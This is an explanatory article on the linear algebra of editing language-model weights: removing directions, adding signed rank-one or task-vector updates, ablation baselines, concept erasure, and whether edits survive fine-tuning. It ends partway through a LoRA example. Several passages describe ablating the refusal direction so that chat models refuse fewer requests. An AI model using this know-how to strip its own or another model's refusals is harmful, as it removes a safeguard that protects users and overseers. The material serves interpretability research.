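# Removing parameter directions versus adding signed updates to edit a model's behavior

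## The two kinds of edit and the algebra that connects them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices and adjusted during training. Developers who want a trained model to behave differently usually train it further, but they can also edit the weights directly. One kind of edit removes something, either by setting some weights to zero or by removing the part of a matrix that lies along a chosen direction. The other kind adds a matrix of changes, multiplied by a number whose sign and size the developers choose. Developers use both for the same purposes, such as making a chat model refuse fewer requests, and both can act on the same directions. Their effects can still differ, and linear algebra shows where the difference arises.

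### Directions, subspaces and updates

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, or list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose attention heads move information from one token to another, and an MLP block, a small network that works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector that links the layers the residual stream. Every attention head and MLP block takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back through another. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

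These edits mostly change the matrices that write to this stream. These are typically the token embedding, the output matrix of each attention block and the last matrix of each MLP (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026). One such matrix, W, maps an input x to the output y = Wx, which goes into the stream.

A direction in the output space of W is a vector u of length 1 with as many entries as y. The number uᵀy is the component of y along u. It measures how far y extends in that direction, and is negative if y extends the opposite way. Multiplying u by this number gives the part of y that lies along u, so the matrix u·uᵀ is a projector that keeps that part of any vector and drops the rest. The matrix I − u·uᵀ removes that part and keeps the rest (I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged). A subspace is the set of all combinations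 of a few directions. If those directions are perpendicular and form the columns of a matrix V, the projector onto the subspace is V·Vᵀ.

Many of the directions used in these edits come from steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations (the vectors inside it as it runs) when it shows a behavior and when it does not. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed one from harmful and harmless instructions. They point out that both its direction and its length are meaningful, and that the length is the distance between the two averages. Dividing the steering vector by its length gives the unit vector u.

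The update of an edit is the edited matrix minus the original, ΔW = W' − W. Its energy is the sum of its squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm), which measures size and ignores sign. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, also produces an update. A task vector is the update to all of a model's weights from fine-tuning on one task. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original matrix and trains only an update of the form ΔW = B·A, times a constant. B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so their product is a sum of a few pieces, each one column of B times one row of A.

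### Removal

The deleting edit has the formula

W' = W − c·u·uᵀ·W

and with c = 1 it is removal. Arditi and colleagues derived that case from an operation on activations, directional ablation, which subtracts from every vector in the residual stream its part along u. Matrix multiplication lets one regroup (I − u·uᵀ)(Wx) as ((I − u·uᵀ)W)x, so an editor can change the matrix once and then run the model as usual. The two operations match only if the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream, along with any output biases (constant vectors that a layer adds whatever its input). If the editor changes one matrix alone, the others go on adding along u.

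The coefficient c sets how much goes. Multiplying the formula by uᵀ gives

uᵀW'x = (1 − c)·uᵀWx

while every component perpendicular to u stays as it was. At c = 0.5 the component along u shrinks to half. At c = 1 it vanishes, whatever the input. At c = 2 the factor is −1, so the component keeps its size and reverses. Below zero the edit amplifies: c = −1 doubles the component. Glass and colleagues use the formula both for partial suppression and, with the sign changed, for amplification. They note that amplification cannot induce a feature that was absent before, because it only scales what is already there. The same goes for reversal, since minus zero is zero.

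In *Deep Delta Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) build the matrix I − c·u·uᵀ into a transformer's layers instead of using it to edit a finished model, but the same algebra applies to editing. The matrix has an inverse for every c except 1. An editor can undo c = 0.5, which halves the component along u, by applying c = −1, which doubles it. The c = 2 edit undoes itself because it reflects each output across the plane perpendicular to u, and a second reflection brings the vector back, as *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) explains. No value of c undoes removal (c = 1), which erases uᵀW, the row of numbers that held everything W contributed along u. Restoring that row requires a saved copy.

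Removing a subspace instead of a single direction gives W' = (I − V·Vᵀ)W. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) applies the same projector to an update instead of to the weights, ΔW' = (I − V·Vᵀ)ΔW. This is milder because it removes only what fine-tuning added in the subspace and leaves the original weights unchanged there.

### Addition

The simplest additive edit is

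W' = W + α·u·kᵀ

where k is a direction in the input space of W and α is any number, positive or negative. The update α·u·kᵀ is a rank-one edit, and its energy is α². A LoRA update is a sum of several such terms. For an input x, the rank-one edit shifts the output by α·u·(kᵀx). Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, who build edits of this form from steering vectors, separate the three roles: u sets the direction in which the output moves, k determines which inputs trigger the move, and the coefficient (λ in their notation) sets its strength. The sign of the shift depends on α and on kᵀx together. An input with a negative component along k moves the output the opposite way.

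Steering a running model lacks this dependence on the input. It adds the steering vector v, times a coefficient, to the activation whatever the input was. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering in one formula,

(W + m₁·ΔW)x + (b + m₂·Δb)

where b is the layer's bias and m₁ and m₂ are coefficients. LoRA in its usual form changes only W, steering changes only b, and ordinary fine-tuning can change both. Glass and colleagues hold that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which sounds like a contradiction but is true of the matrix. Any matrix turns a zero input into a zero output, so no change to W can supply a constant.

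Doubling α exactly doubles the shift at the output of W, and changing the sign of α exactly reverses it. Later layers are not linear, so the rule is only approximate there. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) expands a model's later activations in terms of the coefficients on several LoRA updates. The expansion has a term proportional to the coefficients and a remainder whose bound grows with the square of their size. The effects of small edits on later layers therefore come close to doubling when α doubles and reversing when its sign changes, but the effects of large edits may not.

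### Removal as a special addition

The row uᵀW is the transpose of the column Wᵀu, so the term that removal subtracts is a column times a row, the same form as the additive edit. Write ‖Wᵀu‖ for the length of that column and set

k = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖ and α = −c·‖Wᵀu‖.

Then W − c·u·uᵀ·W and W + α·u·kᵀ are the same matrix. (If Wᵀu is zero, W writes nothing along u and removal has nothing to do.)

Removal is thus an addition in which the editor chooses only u. The existing weights determine k and the size of α, and the sign of α is always the one that cancels the existing component along u. Trained networks may also remove information this way. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and attention heads clear information from the residual stream by reading it in and writing out its negative.

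Sun and colleagues derive the same k differently. They look for the input direction that makes the shift along u vary in step with what the component already writes there, and find that it is Wᵀu. Their additive edit therefore has the same u and k as removal and differs only in its coefficient, c. Its energy is c²·‖Wᵀu‖², which does not depend on the sign of c. Edits with c = 1 and c = −1 have equal energy and the same two directions, but one deletes the component and the other doubles it.

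Some additive edits lie in between, because the editor picks a target and the present weights determine how much to add. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat W as a memory that returns a stored value for each input key. They compute the rank-one edit that makes the output for a key k exactly equal to a new value v while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. When k has length 1 and the inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread, their formula reduces to

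W' = W + (v − Wk)·kᵀ

and the editor adds only the gap between the wanted output and the present one. The plain rule for such memories adds v·kᵀ regardless of what is stored, a contrast that *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) draws between simple outer-product updates and the "delta rule".

### Flipping the direction and repeating the edit

Replacing u with −u leaves removal unchanged, because (−u)(−u)ᵀ = uuᵀ. When removal is written as an additive update, k = Wᵀu/‖Wᵀu‖ changes sign along with u, so the two minus signs cancel. If k is instead chosen independently of u, the additive update changes sign, and so does every shift it causes. The steering vector for removal can therefore be computed as harmful minus harmless or the reverse, but using the wrong order in such an additive edit strengthens the behavior it was meant to suppress.

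Applying a full removal (c = 1) a second time changes nothing, because the first removal left no component along u. With other values of c, the effect compounds, so two rounds of c = 0.5 leave a quarter of the component. Adding α·u·kᵀ twice is the same as adding 2α·u·kᵀ once, and each further addition changes the weights by the same amount again. Repeating the edit of Meng and colleagues changes nothing, as with full removal, because the gap v − Wk is zero after the first round.

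Removal stops when the component along u reaches zero, which limits what it can do. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that ablation offers no control over how strongly the model expresses a concept beyond that point, and doesn't guarantee that the remaining vector is meaningful in activation space. Zero may not be a neutral value for the model. If ordinary, harmless text has an average component of 3 along u, setting it to zero moves the activations away from those of ordinary text. Adding a fixed vector after ablation sets the component to a chosen value instead.

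Adding an update is easier to undo than removing a direction. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting B·A recovers the original weights, and one can then add the update for a different task.

### A worked example

Let W = [[3, 1], [0, 2]], with the rows in brackets, and let u = (1, 0), so the component along u is the first entry of the output. Then uᵀW is the top row, (3, 1), and removal sets that row to zero. Removal is equivalent to an additive edit with k = (3, 1)/√10 and α = −√10 ≈ −3.16. The additive edit in the table uses k = (1, 0) and α = −6 instead. The last line adds the constant vector −6·u to the output, as steering would.

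| Edit | Matrix | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (−1, 1) | Output for (1, −3) | Energy of ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [[3, 1], [0, 2]] | (4, 2) | (−2, 2) | (0, −6) | 0 |
| c = 0.5 | [[1.5, 0.5], [0, 2]] | (2, 2) | (−1, 2) | (0, −6) | 2.5 |
| c = 1 (removal) | [[0, 0], [0, 2]] | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, −6) | 10 |
| c = 2 | [[−3, −1], [0, 2]] | (−4, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, −6) | 40 |
| c = −1 | [[6, 2], [0, 2]] | (8, 2) | (−4, 2) | (0, −6) | 10 |
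| Add −6·u·kᵀ | [[−3, 1], [0, 2]] | (−2, 2) | (4, 2) | (−6, −6) | 36 |
| Add −6·u to the output | [[3, 1], [0, 2]] | (−2, 2) | (−8, 2) | (−6, −6) | 0 |

None of the edits changes the second entry of any output. For the input (1, 1), the additive edit lowers the first entry from 4 to −2. For (−1, 1), it raises the first entry from −2 to 4, because kᵀx is now −1 and the push changes from −6 to +6. Someone who tested the edit only on inputs like (1, 1) would conclude that it suppresses whatever u represents, but it has the opposite effect on the half of the plane where kᵀx is negative. The constant offset lowers the first entry by 6 for every input.

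The two families differ more sharply on the input (1, −3). W's output for this input has no component along u, so no value of c has any effect, while the additive edit and the offset both add −6 along u.

A target-setting edit can also produce the −6. The original output for k is (3, 0), so a target of (−3, 0) leaves a gap of −6 along u. Repeating the plain addition would take the top-left weight from −3 to −9, whereas recomputing the gap first would leave it at −3. After the additive edit, removing u from the update restores W and the output (4, 2) for the input (1, 1), while removing u from the edited weights gives (0, 2) for the same input.

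Describing an update only by its directions leaves out its sign and size. Kim and colleagues, for instance, compare two updates by how much their output subspaces overlap, with a score of 1 when the subspaces coincide. The measure deliberately separates direction from magnitude, so ΔW scores 1 against both −ΔW and 10·ΔW. But a model that receives ΔW may behave quite differently from one that receives −ΔW or one from which an editor has removed the whole subspace.

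## Removing directions and zeroing weights

Every removal sets some numbers to zero, and the forms of removal differ in the coordinates the editor uses to choose those numbers. Take perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂, … that span the output space of a matrix W, and v₁, v₂, … that span its input space. The number

C_ij = u_iᵀ·W·v_j

measures how strongly W writes along u_i when it reads an input along v_j. W is the sum of the pieces C_ij·u_i·v_jᵀ, and an editor deletes a piece by setting its C_ij to zero.

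| What the editor removes | Vectors used | Entries of C set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | Coordinate axes | One entry |
| One MLP neuron | Coordinate axes | One column of the MLP's last matrix |
| One attention head | Coordinate axes | A block of columns of the attention output matrix |
| A direction u | Any output vectors that include u | The row for u, in every matrix that writes to the residual stream |
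| Small singular values | Singular vectors of W | The smallest diagonal entries (all entries off the diagonal are already zero) |
| Low-curvature pieces | Vectors computed from training data | Entries for pairs with low curvature |

### Weights, neurons, heads and directions

If the vectors are the coordinate axes, C is W itself and each entry is a single weight. An MLP neuron's activation multiplies one column of the MLP's last matrix, so zeroing that column has the same effect as holding the neuron at zero. Each attention head has its own block of columns in the attention output matrix, and zeroing that block removes the head's contribution to the output.

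Zeroing a neuron blocks one input to a matrix, so that neuron can no longer write in any direction, but other neurons and heads may still write the same information. Projecting out a direction u instead blocks one direction of a matrix's output. Applying this projection to every matrix that writes to the residual stream stops all of them from writing along u. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, that edit changes every layer but removes only one dimension.

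### Projecting a subspace out of an update

Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, projected a subspace out of an update during training. They had found that a skill learned in one answer format often fails to appear in another. On one task, training a model to answer with a bare span of text raised its accuracy in that format by 41 to 46 points, while accuracy in three other formats barely changed. They suspected that a few directions in the update tied the skill to its format, and that removing them would let the skill transfer to other formats.

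They used LoRA, whose update is the product B·A. They used the gradients for B to estimate three directions that reflect the answer format. Each direction is a pattern of changes to B's weights, not a direction in a layer's output. At every training step, they projected the three directions out of the optimizer's update before applying it.

The first version of the edit removed only about 0.003% of the update's energy, because Gan and colleagues had estimated the directions with one random seed and trained with another. LoRA starts from a random A, and the gradient for B is G·Aᵀ (times a constant), where G is the gradient for the full matrix. The same desired change to the full matrix therefore appears as a different pattern in B when A starts from a different seed. Once the seeds matched, the projection removed 6.5% of the energy. The form (I − V·Vᵀ)ΔW avoids this problem if V lies in the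 layer's output space, whose coordinates do not depend on how LoRA splits the update into B and A.

The corrected edit still didn't extend the skill to other formats. Across five seeds, accuracy in those formats rose by 0.25 points on one task (95% interval −2.65 to 2.65) and by 1.05 points on another (0 to 2.75). Gan and colleagues had set 5 points as the threshold for success before running the test. The result is evidence against the idea that these three directions restrict the skill to its format. The same result from the mismatched version would have been uninformative because that version had left the update practically intact. Only a log of the removed energy could distinguish the two cases.

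### Dropping small or low-curvature pieces

Singular value decomposition chooses the vectors u_i and v_j so that C is nonzero only on its diagonal, whose entries are the singular values. Dropping the smallest singular values gives the closest matrix of lower rank, so directions are removed based on size alone.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, chose pieces by a different measure. They wanted to stop a model from reciting training text without giving the editing step a list of passages to forget. For each MLP matrix they edited, the method has four steps:

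1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model, and record the inputs a to the matrix and the loss gradients g at its output.
2. Average a·aᵀ into a matrix A and g·gᵀ into a matrix G. (This A has nothing to do with LoRA's.)
3. Use the eigenvectors of G as the u_i, with eigenvalues λ_i, and the eigenvectors of A as the v_j, with eigenvalues μ_j. The product λ_i·μ_j estimates the curvature of the average loss along the piece u_i·v_jᵀ, which is how sharply the loss bends as that piece of the weights changes.
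4. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a set share of the total (60% in the language models), and zero C_ij for all the others.

Researchers can look for memorized text in directions of low average curvature, even though earlier work linked memorization to high curvature. The loss on a single memorized passage does curve sharply, but the sharp direction differs from passage to passage. Its curvature therefore nearly disappears in an average over many passages, while directions that many inputs share keep high curvature.

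Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They collected passages where the model, given 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly, and famous historical quotes that it completed word for word. One comparison method, BalancedSubnet, zeroes individual weights through a mask trained on memorized passages. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

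| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotes recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Zeroing single weights (BalancedSubnet) | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Dropping small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Dropping low-curvature pieces | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

The trained mask worked well on the kind of passage it was trained on but poorly on the quotes. The other two edits also worked on the quotes. They performed almost equally on the 7-billion-parameter model, which weakens the case that curvature is the right criterion. The 1-billion-parameter model supports that case better, since the curvature edit left 27.7% of quotes intact and singular-value truncation left 39.6%. Results from an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels also support it. Both edits cut the classifier's memorized answers from 81.6% to 3.5%, but it gave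 the true label for 66.5% of those images after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after truncation. The curvature edit still needs some labeled examples, because Merullo and colleagues used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

The edit also damaged untargeted abilities. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions whose answer was in a supplied text, but only 74–86% on questions that required recalling a fact and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on recalled facts fell most for rare kinds, with a 78% drop in naming a company's chief executive, and hardly changed for common kinds.

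A second-order estimate helps explain such losses. Deleting the piece with coefficient C_ij raises the average loss by roughly ½·C_ij²·λ_i·μ_j. Truncation and the curvature rule each use only part of this estimate, since truncation ranks pieces by the size of C and the curvature rule ranks them by λ_i·μ_j. Even the full product is an average over ordinary text, so it gives little weight to a piece that matters only for arithmetic.

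### Why zero may not be neutral

If the component of a layer's output along u averages 5 over all inputs, zeroing it shifts what later layers receive by 5 on average, possibly into a range they never met in training. Replacing it with 5 deletes just as much information, since the component no longer depends on the input, but introduces no average shift. For a component z and any constant replacement a, the average squared change is

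Var(z) + (mean of z − a)²

and the mean makes the second term zero. To build this into the weights, an editor projects u out of W and its bias, then adds 5·u to the bias.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which such a replacement can hurt a model. Deletion is the loss of what the component said about the input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value does by itself, either because it makes the input look like a different one or because it clashes with the rest of the activations. Zero ablation and mean ablation delete the same information, so any difference in the damage they do comes from spoofing. Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the constant

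a* = the value of a that gives the lowest average loss when a replaces the component

where the loss measures how far the altered model's predictions move from the original ones. By construction no other constant does less damage. It can differ from the mean because the loss is not a squared distance. It has no closed formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, uses the same recipe with up to 1,000 steps.

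Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical head or block, almost nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing came from using zero as the replacement value rather than from the missing information.

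Zeroing also distorted the ranking of which components matter. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of a more careful method, which replaces a component's value with the one it takes when the names in the sentence are changed. The rank correlation with that method was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation has a drawback for permanent edits. The best constant depends on the inputs used to compute it, so a constant tuned to sentences about Mary and John may work poorly on other text.

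### Affine concept erasure

*LEACE* (2023) derives a replacement that, unlike a constant, depends on the rest of the activation vector. It aims to stop every linear classifier from detecting a concept, such as a word's part of speech, while changing the activations as little as possible. The paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same for every class.

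For a concept with two classes, let d be the difference between the class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the LEACE formula reduces to

x' = x − d·[dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Mean ablation along d has the same form as LEACE, but without the two Σ⁻¹ terms. Both edits subtract a multiple of d and leave the overall average unchanged. Mean ablation measures the amount to subtract along d, while LEACE measures it along Σ⁻¹d, which accounts for how the components vary together. This makes LEACE an oblique projection. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, in coordinates rescaled so that the data vary equally in all directions, LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-class concept.

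A small example shows what the covariance adds. Suppose activations have two components with covariance 1. The first has mean 5 and variance 2, and the second has mean 0 and variance 1. The classes differ only in the mean of the first component.

| Edit | New first component | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 27 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 2 |
| LEACE | 5 + second component | 1 |

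All three edits make the class averages equal. LEACE causes half the disturbance of mean ablation because it replaces the first component with its best linear estimate from the second, which keeps whatever the two components shared.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still rank the classes above chance after erasure. If one class always scores 0 and the other scores −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 one-third of the time, both average 0, but a random member of the first class outranks a random member of the second two times out of three. Nonlinear layers may detect such remaining differences. To erase a concept from a whole network, *LEACE* applies the formula at every layer in turn. A variant named SPLINCE also requires the activations to keep their covariance with the label of a task the developer cares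 about.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A good replacement value limits the harm from a deletion, but the editor still has to decide what to delete. A weight's size is the easiest guide to use, and Turner, Wu and Batson tested how reliable it is in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit (a token, a position, a learned feature or the output score of a possible next token) on another, and is computed by multiplying the model's original matrices.

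They scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one deletes the weight, so it has a sign. It is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it makes them worse. For a weight w from a source with activity s to an output token with probability p, effectiveness is

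½·w²·(average of s²·p·(1 − p))

and the average can outweigh w². Take a weight of 4 whose source is active (s = 1) on one token in 1,000, when the target has a probability of 0.001. Its effectiveness is about 0.000008. A weight of 0.5 whose source is active on one token in 100, when the target has a probability of 0.3, scores about 0.00026. The second weight is an eighth of the size and has about 33 times the effect.

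In the trained model, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output favored "utions" as the next token, a sequence that never occurs in the training data. This weight was harmful whenever it had any effect, but it was only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Keeping only the largest weights would have preserved it and removed smaller ones that the model relied on. Across the whole model, deleting the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 from 3.38, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. Deleting the same numbers of weights in order of raw size did far more damage.

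Effectiveness also measures size, not whether a weight helps. The most effective weights were all helpful, but in the middle range helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so a cutoff there deletes some of each. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Measuring helpfulness directly would show which weights help on average, but it takes a lot of data even in a model this small, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate the averages.

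These results cannot be applied directly as an edit, because each virtual weight is a product of shared matrices and no change to the original parameters deletes only a single virtual weight.

### Choosing what can be deleted by deleting it

Ablation-based parameter decomposition searches for pieces of the weights that the model can do without. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split 24 matrices of a four-layer language model into 38,912 rank-one pieces. The pieces and a small correction term add up to the original matrices. The authors trained the pieces alongside a second network that gives each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. It should be possible to delete all or part of a piece where g = 0, but not where g = 1.

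Training enforces this by multiplying each piece by a mask between g and 1 and penalizing any change in the model's output. Some masks are random, and an optimizer chooses others to change the output as much as possible within that range. Further penalties push the importances down, so a piece keeps a high importance only if the model needs it.

Because the masks vary independently, a piece counts as deletable only if the model can lose it in any combination with other deletable pieces. For example, if one piece writes +3 along a direction and another writes −3, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one shifts the output by 3. Braun and colleagues therefore count both as important, even though both would seem unimportant if they were only deleted together.

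About 10,000 of the pieces had an effect, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. Keeping only pieces with importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When an optimizer had 20 steps to search for the worst permitted masks, the divergence from the original output was 0.83, and with 160 steps it was 25. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but the claim that unimportant pieces can be deleted in any combination holds only approximately. It also applies to only one position at a time. A piece that is idle on one word may be essential on the next, so low importance at one position does not justify deleting it permanently.

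### Whether an embedded edit lasts

Developers often fine-tune a model again after someone has edited it. Glass and colleagues tested whether edits survive this in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one of their two experiments, they made answers shorter by amplifying a direction for brevity, an edit that has the form of the removal formula with a negative c. They tuned the edit's strength layer by layer because doubling the component everywhere had produced broken text.

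The edit cut the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens on prompts that asked for a brief summary. The average was 68.6 tokens after further supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and 59.4 after reinforcement learning against a reward model. Unedited models averaged 95.9 tokens after the same reinforcement learning, so the short answers came from the edit.

The models responded differently to supervised fine-tuning, which the average does not show. The three Llama models stayed as brief as before or became briefer. SOLAR-10.7B rose from 72.1 tokens to 128.2, slightly above its original 126.5, and Qwen3-14B lost most of its much smaller reduction.

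To see whether training had undone the edit itself, Glass and colleagues measured how much W writes along u before the edit, after it and after fine-tuning. Their recovery ratio is

(‖uᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖uᵀW_edited‖) / (‖uᵀW_original‖ − ‖uᵀW_edited‖)

which is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if the original strength has returned. For the brevity edit it averaged 0.04% after supervised fine-tuning and 0.01% after reinforcement learning, and it never exceeded 0.1%, even in the model whose long answers came back completely. Over all 20 runs in the study it averaged 0.4%. The other experiment concerned refusal, where supervised fine-tuning reversed more of the behavior and again left the edit almost untouched.

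Fine-tuning's update, relative to the original weights, was on average 2.9 times as large along the edited direction u as along 1,000 random directions, but it did not rebuild what the edit had removed. In the six runs with a full projection, the row uᵀΔW that fine-tuning added had a mean cosine of only 0.071 with the original row uᵀW. The recovery ratio alone could not have shown this, because after a full projection anything new along u counts as recovery, whether or not it resembles the deleted row.

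Finding the edit intact in the weights therefore does not show that the edited behavior has persisted. Glass and colleagues think the models bypass the edit. They took these measurements only in the attention and MLP output matrices that carry the edit, and did not trace which other parts of SOLAR-10.7B restored its long answers.

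## Adding and subtracting fine-tuning updates

An editor can reuse the update from fine-tuning on one task. If θ_pre stands for all of a model's weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights afterwards, the task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

and the edited weights are

θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ is the coefficient. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced this method. The starting point θ is usually θ_pre. Setting λ = 1 then gives the fine-tuned model, λ = 0 leaves the pretrained model as it was, and a negative λ moves the weights the opposite way from fine-tuning.

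### Deleting, subtracting and projecting

An editor who wants to "remove" a task can use τ in several ways. Take the matrix W = [[3, 1], [0, 2]] from the earlier example, and suppose fine-tuning raises its top-left weight from 3 to 5. The update is [[2, 0], [0, 0]], with output direction u = (1, 0).

| Operation | Resulting matrix | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | [[5, 1], [0, 2]] | (6, 2) | (1, 2) |
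| Delete the update from the fine-tuned model | [[3, 1], [0, 2]] | (4, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Subtract the update from the pretrained model | [[1, 1], [0, 2]] | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Project u out of the pretrained model's outputs | [[0, 0], [0, 2]] | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Project τ out of the pretrained weights | [[0, 1], [0, 2]] | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Deleting the fine-tuning update restores the pretrained model, which doesn't help if that model already had the unwanted behavior. Negation goes further by subtracting the update from the pretrained weights.

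Projecting u out of the outputs also changes the output for the input (0, 1), which fine-tuning had left unchanged. The problem is worse for ordinary fine-tuning, where the update to a matrix usually has full rank. Its columns then span the whole output space, and projecting out all of them would set W to zero, so an editor has to pick a few leading directions.

The last row of the table treats τ as a direction in the space of all weights and projects it out. This is the same as subtracting 1.5τ, but only because the original weight was 3. If it had been −3, the projection would have added 1.5τ, moving the weights in the same direction as fine-tuning.

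### What negation did to CLIP and GPT-2

Ilharco and colleagues first tested negation on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits, and subtracted each task vector in turn. They used accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, as the control.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model, on highly toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original weights. It scored 1,000 generated texts for toxicity and used perplexity on Wikipedia text as the control. The CLIP columns below are for ViT-L/14, the largest version it tested.

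| Model | CLIP: target accuracy | CLIP: control accuracy | GPT-2: toxic texts | GPT-2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 94.0% | 72.6% | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of equal size | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the target data, and here it made the model unusable. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic comments came closer to matching negation, but it left 1.8% of texts toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2, both higher than with negation.

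The random vector had the same size as the task vector in every layer. On CLIP, the random vector and negation both lowered control accuracy by 2.6 points, but the random vector lowered target accuracy by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for negation. The size of the change alone therefore can't explain why negation ruined the eight tasks and spared ImageNet. The GPT-2 control is weaker evidence, because the random vector had no measurable effect there, even on perplexity.

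The random-vector control also doesn't show whether another task's vector would do similar damage, because a random vector among hundreds of millions of weights is almost perpendicular to anything training produces. It can't test the effect of sign either, since reversing a random vector gives another random vector. The evidence on sign comes from the fine-tuned model, since adding τ raises target accuracy to 94.0%, while subtracting the same τ lowers it to 19.0%. The experiment can't show that subtraction works better than removal, because it doesn't test a projection of the same directions. Low accuracy also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model may still tell two classes apart while giving them the wrong labels.

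Ilharco and colleagues also found that a CLIP model with two task vectors added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. With all eight task vectors added, the best model kept 91.2%. Vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Ilharco and colleagues think this limits interference, although individual entries can still have conflicting signs.

Some edits need both signs. To classify the sentiment of Yelp restaurant reviews without labeled examples, Ilharco and colleagues combined three vectors:

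τ = τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

A model trained to classify sentiment in Amazon reviews can be adapted to Yelp reviews by adding an update from training on unlabeled Yelp reviews and subtracting one from training on unlabeled Amazon reviews. The difference between these two updates represents the change of subject. In a small T5 language model, this raised accuracy from 88.6% with Amazon sentiment training alone to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for training on labeled Yelp reviews. In the largest T5 model tested, the gain was only 0.1 points.

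### Negating a LoRA update

A LoRA file stores the two factors B and A instead of the update itself. Reversing the sign of every number in the file therefore does nothing. With B = (1, 2)ᵀ and A = (3, −1),

BA = [[3, −1], [6, −2]]

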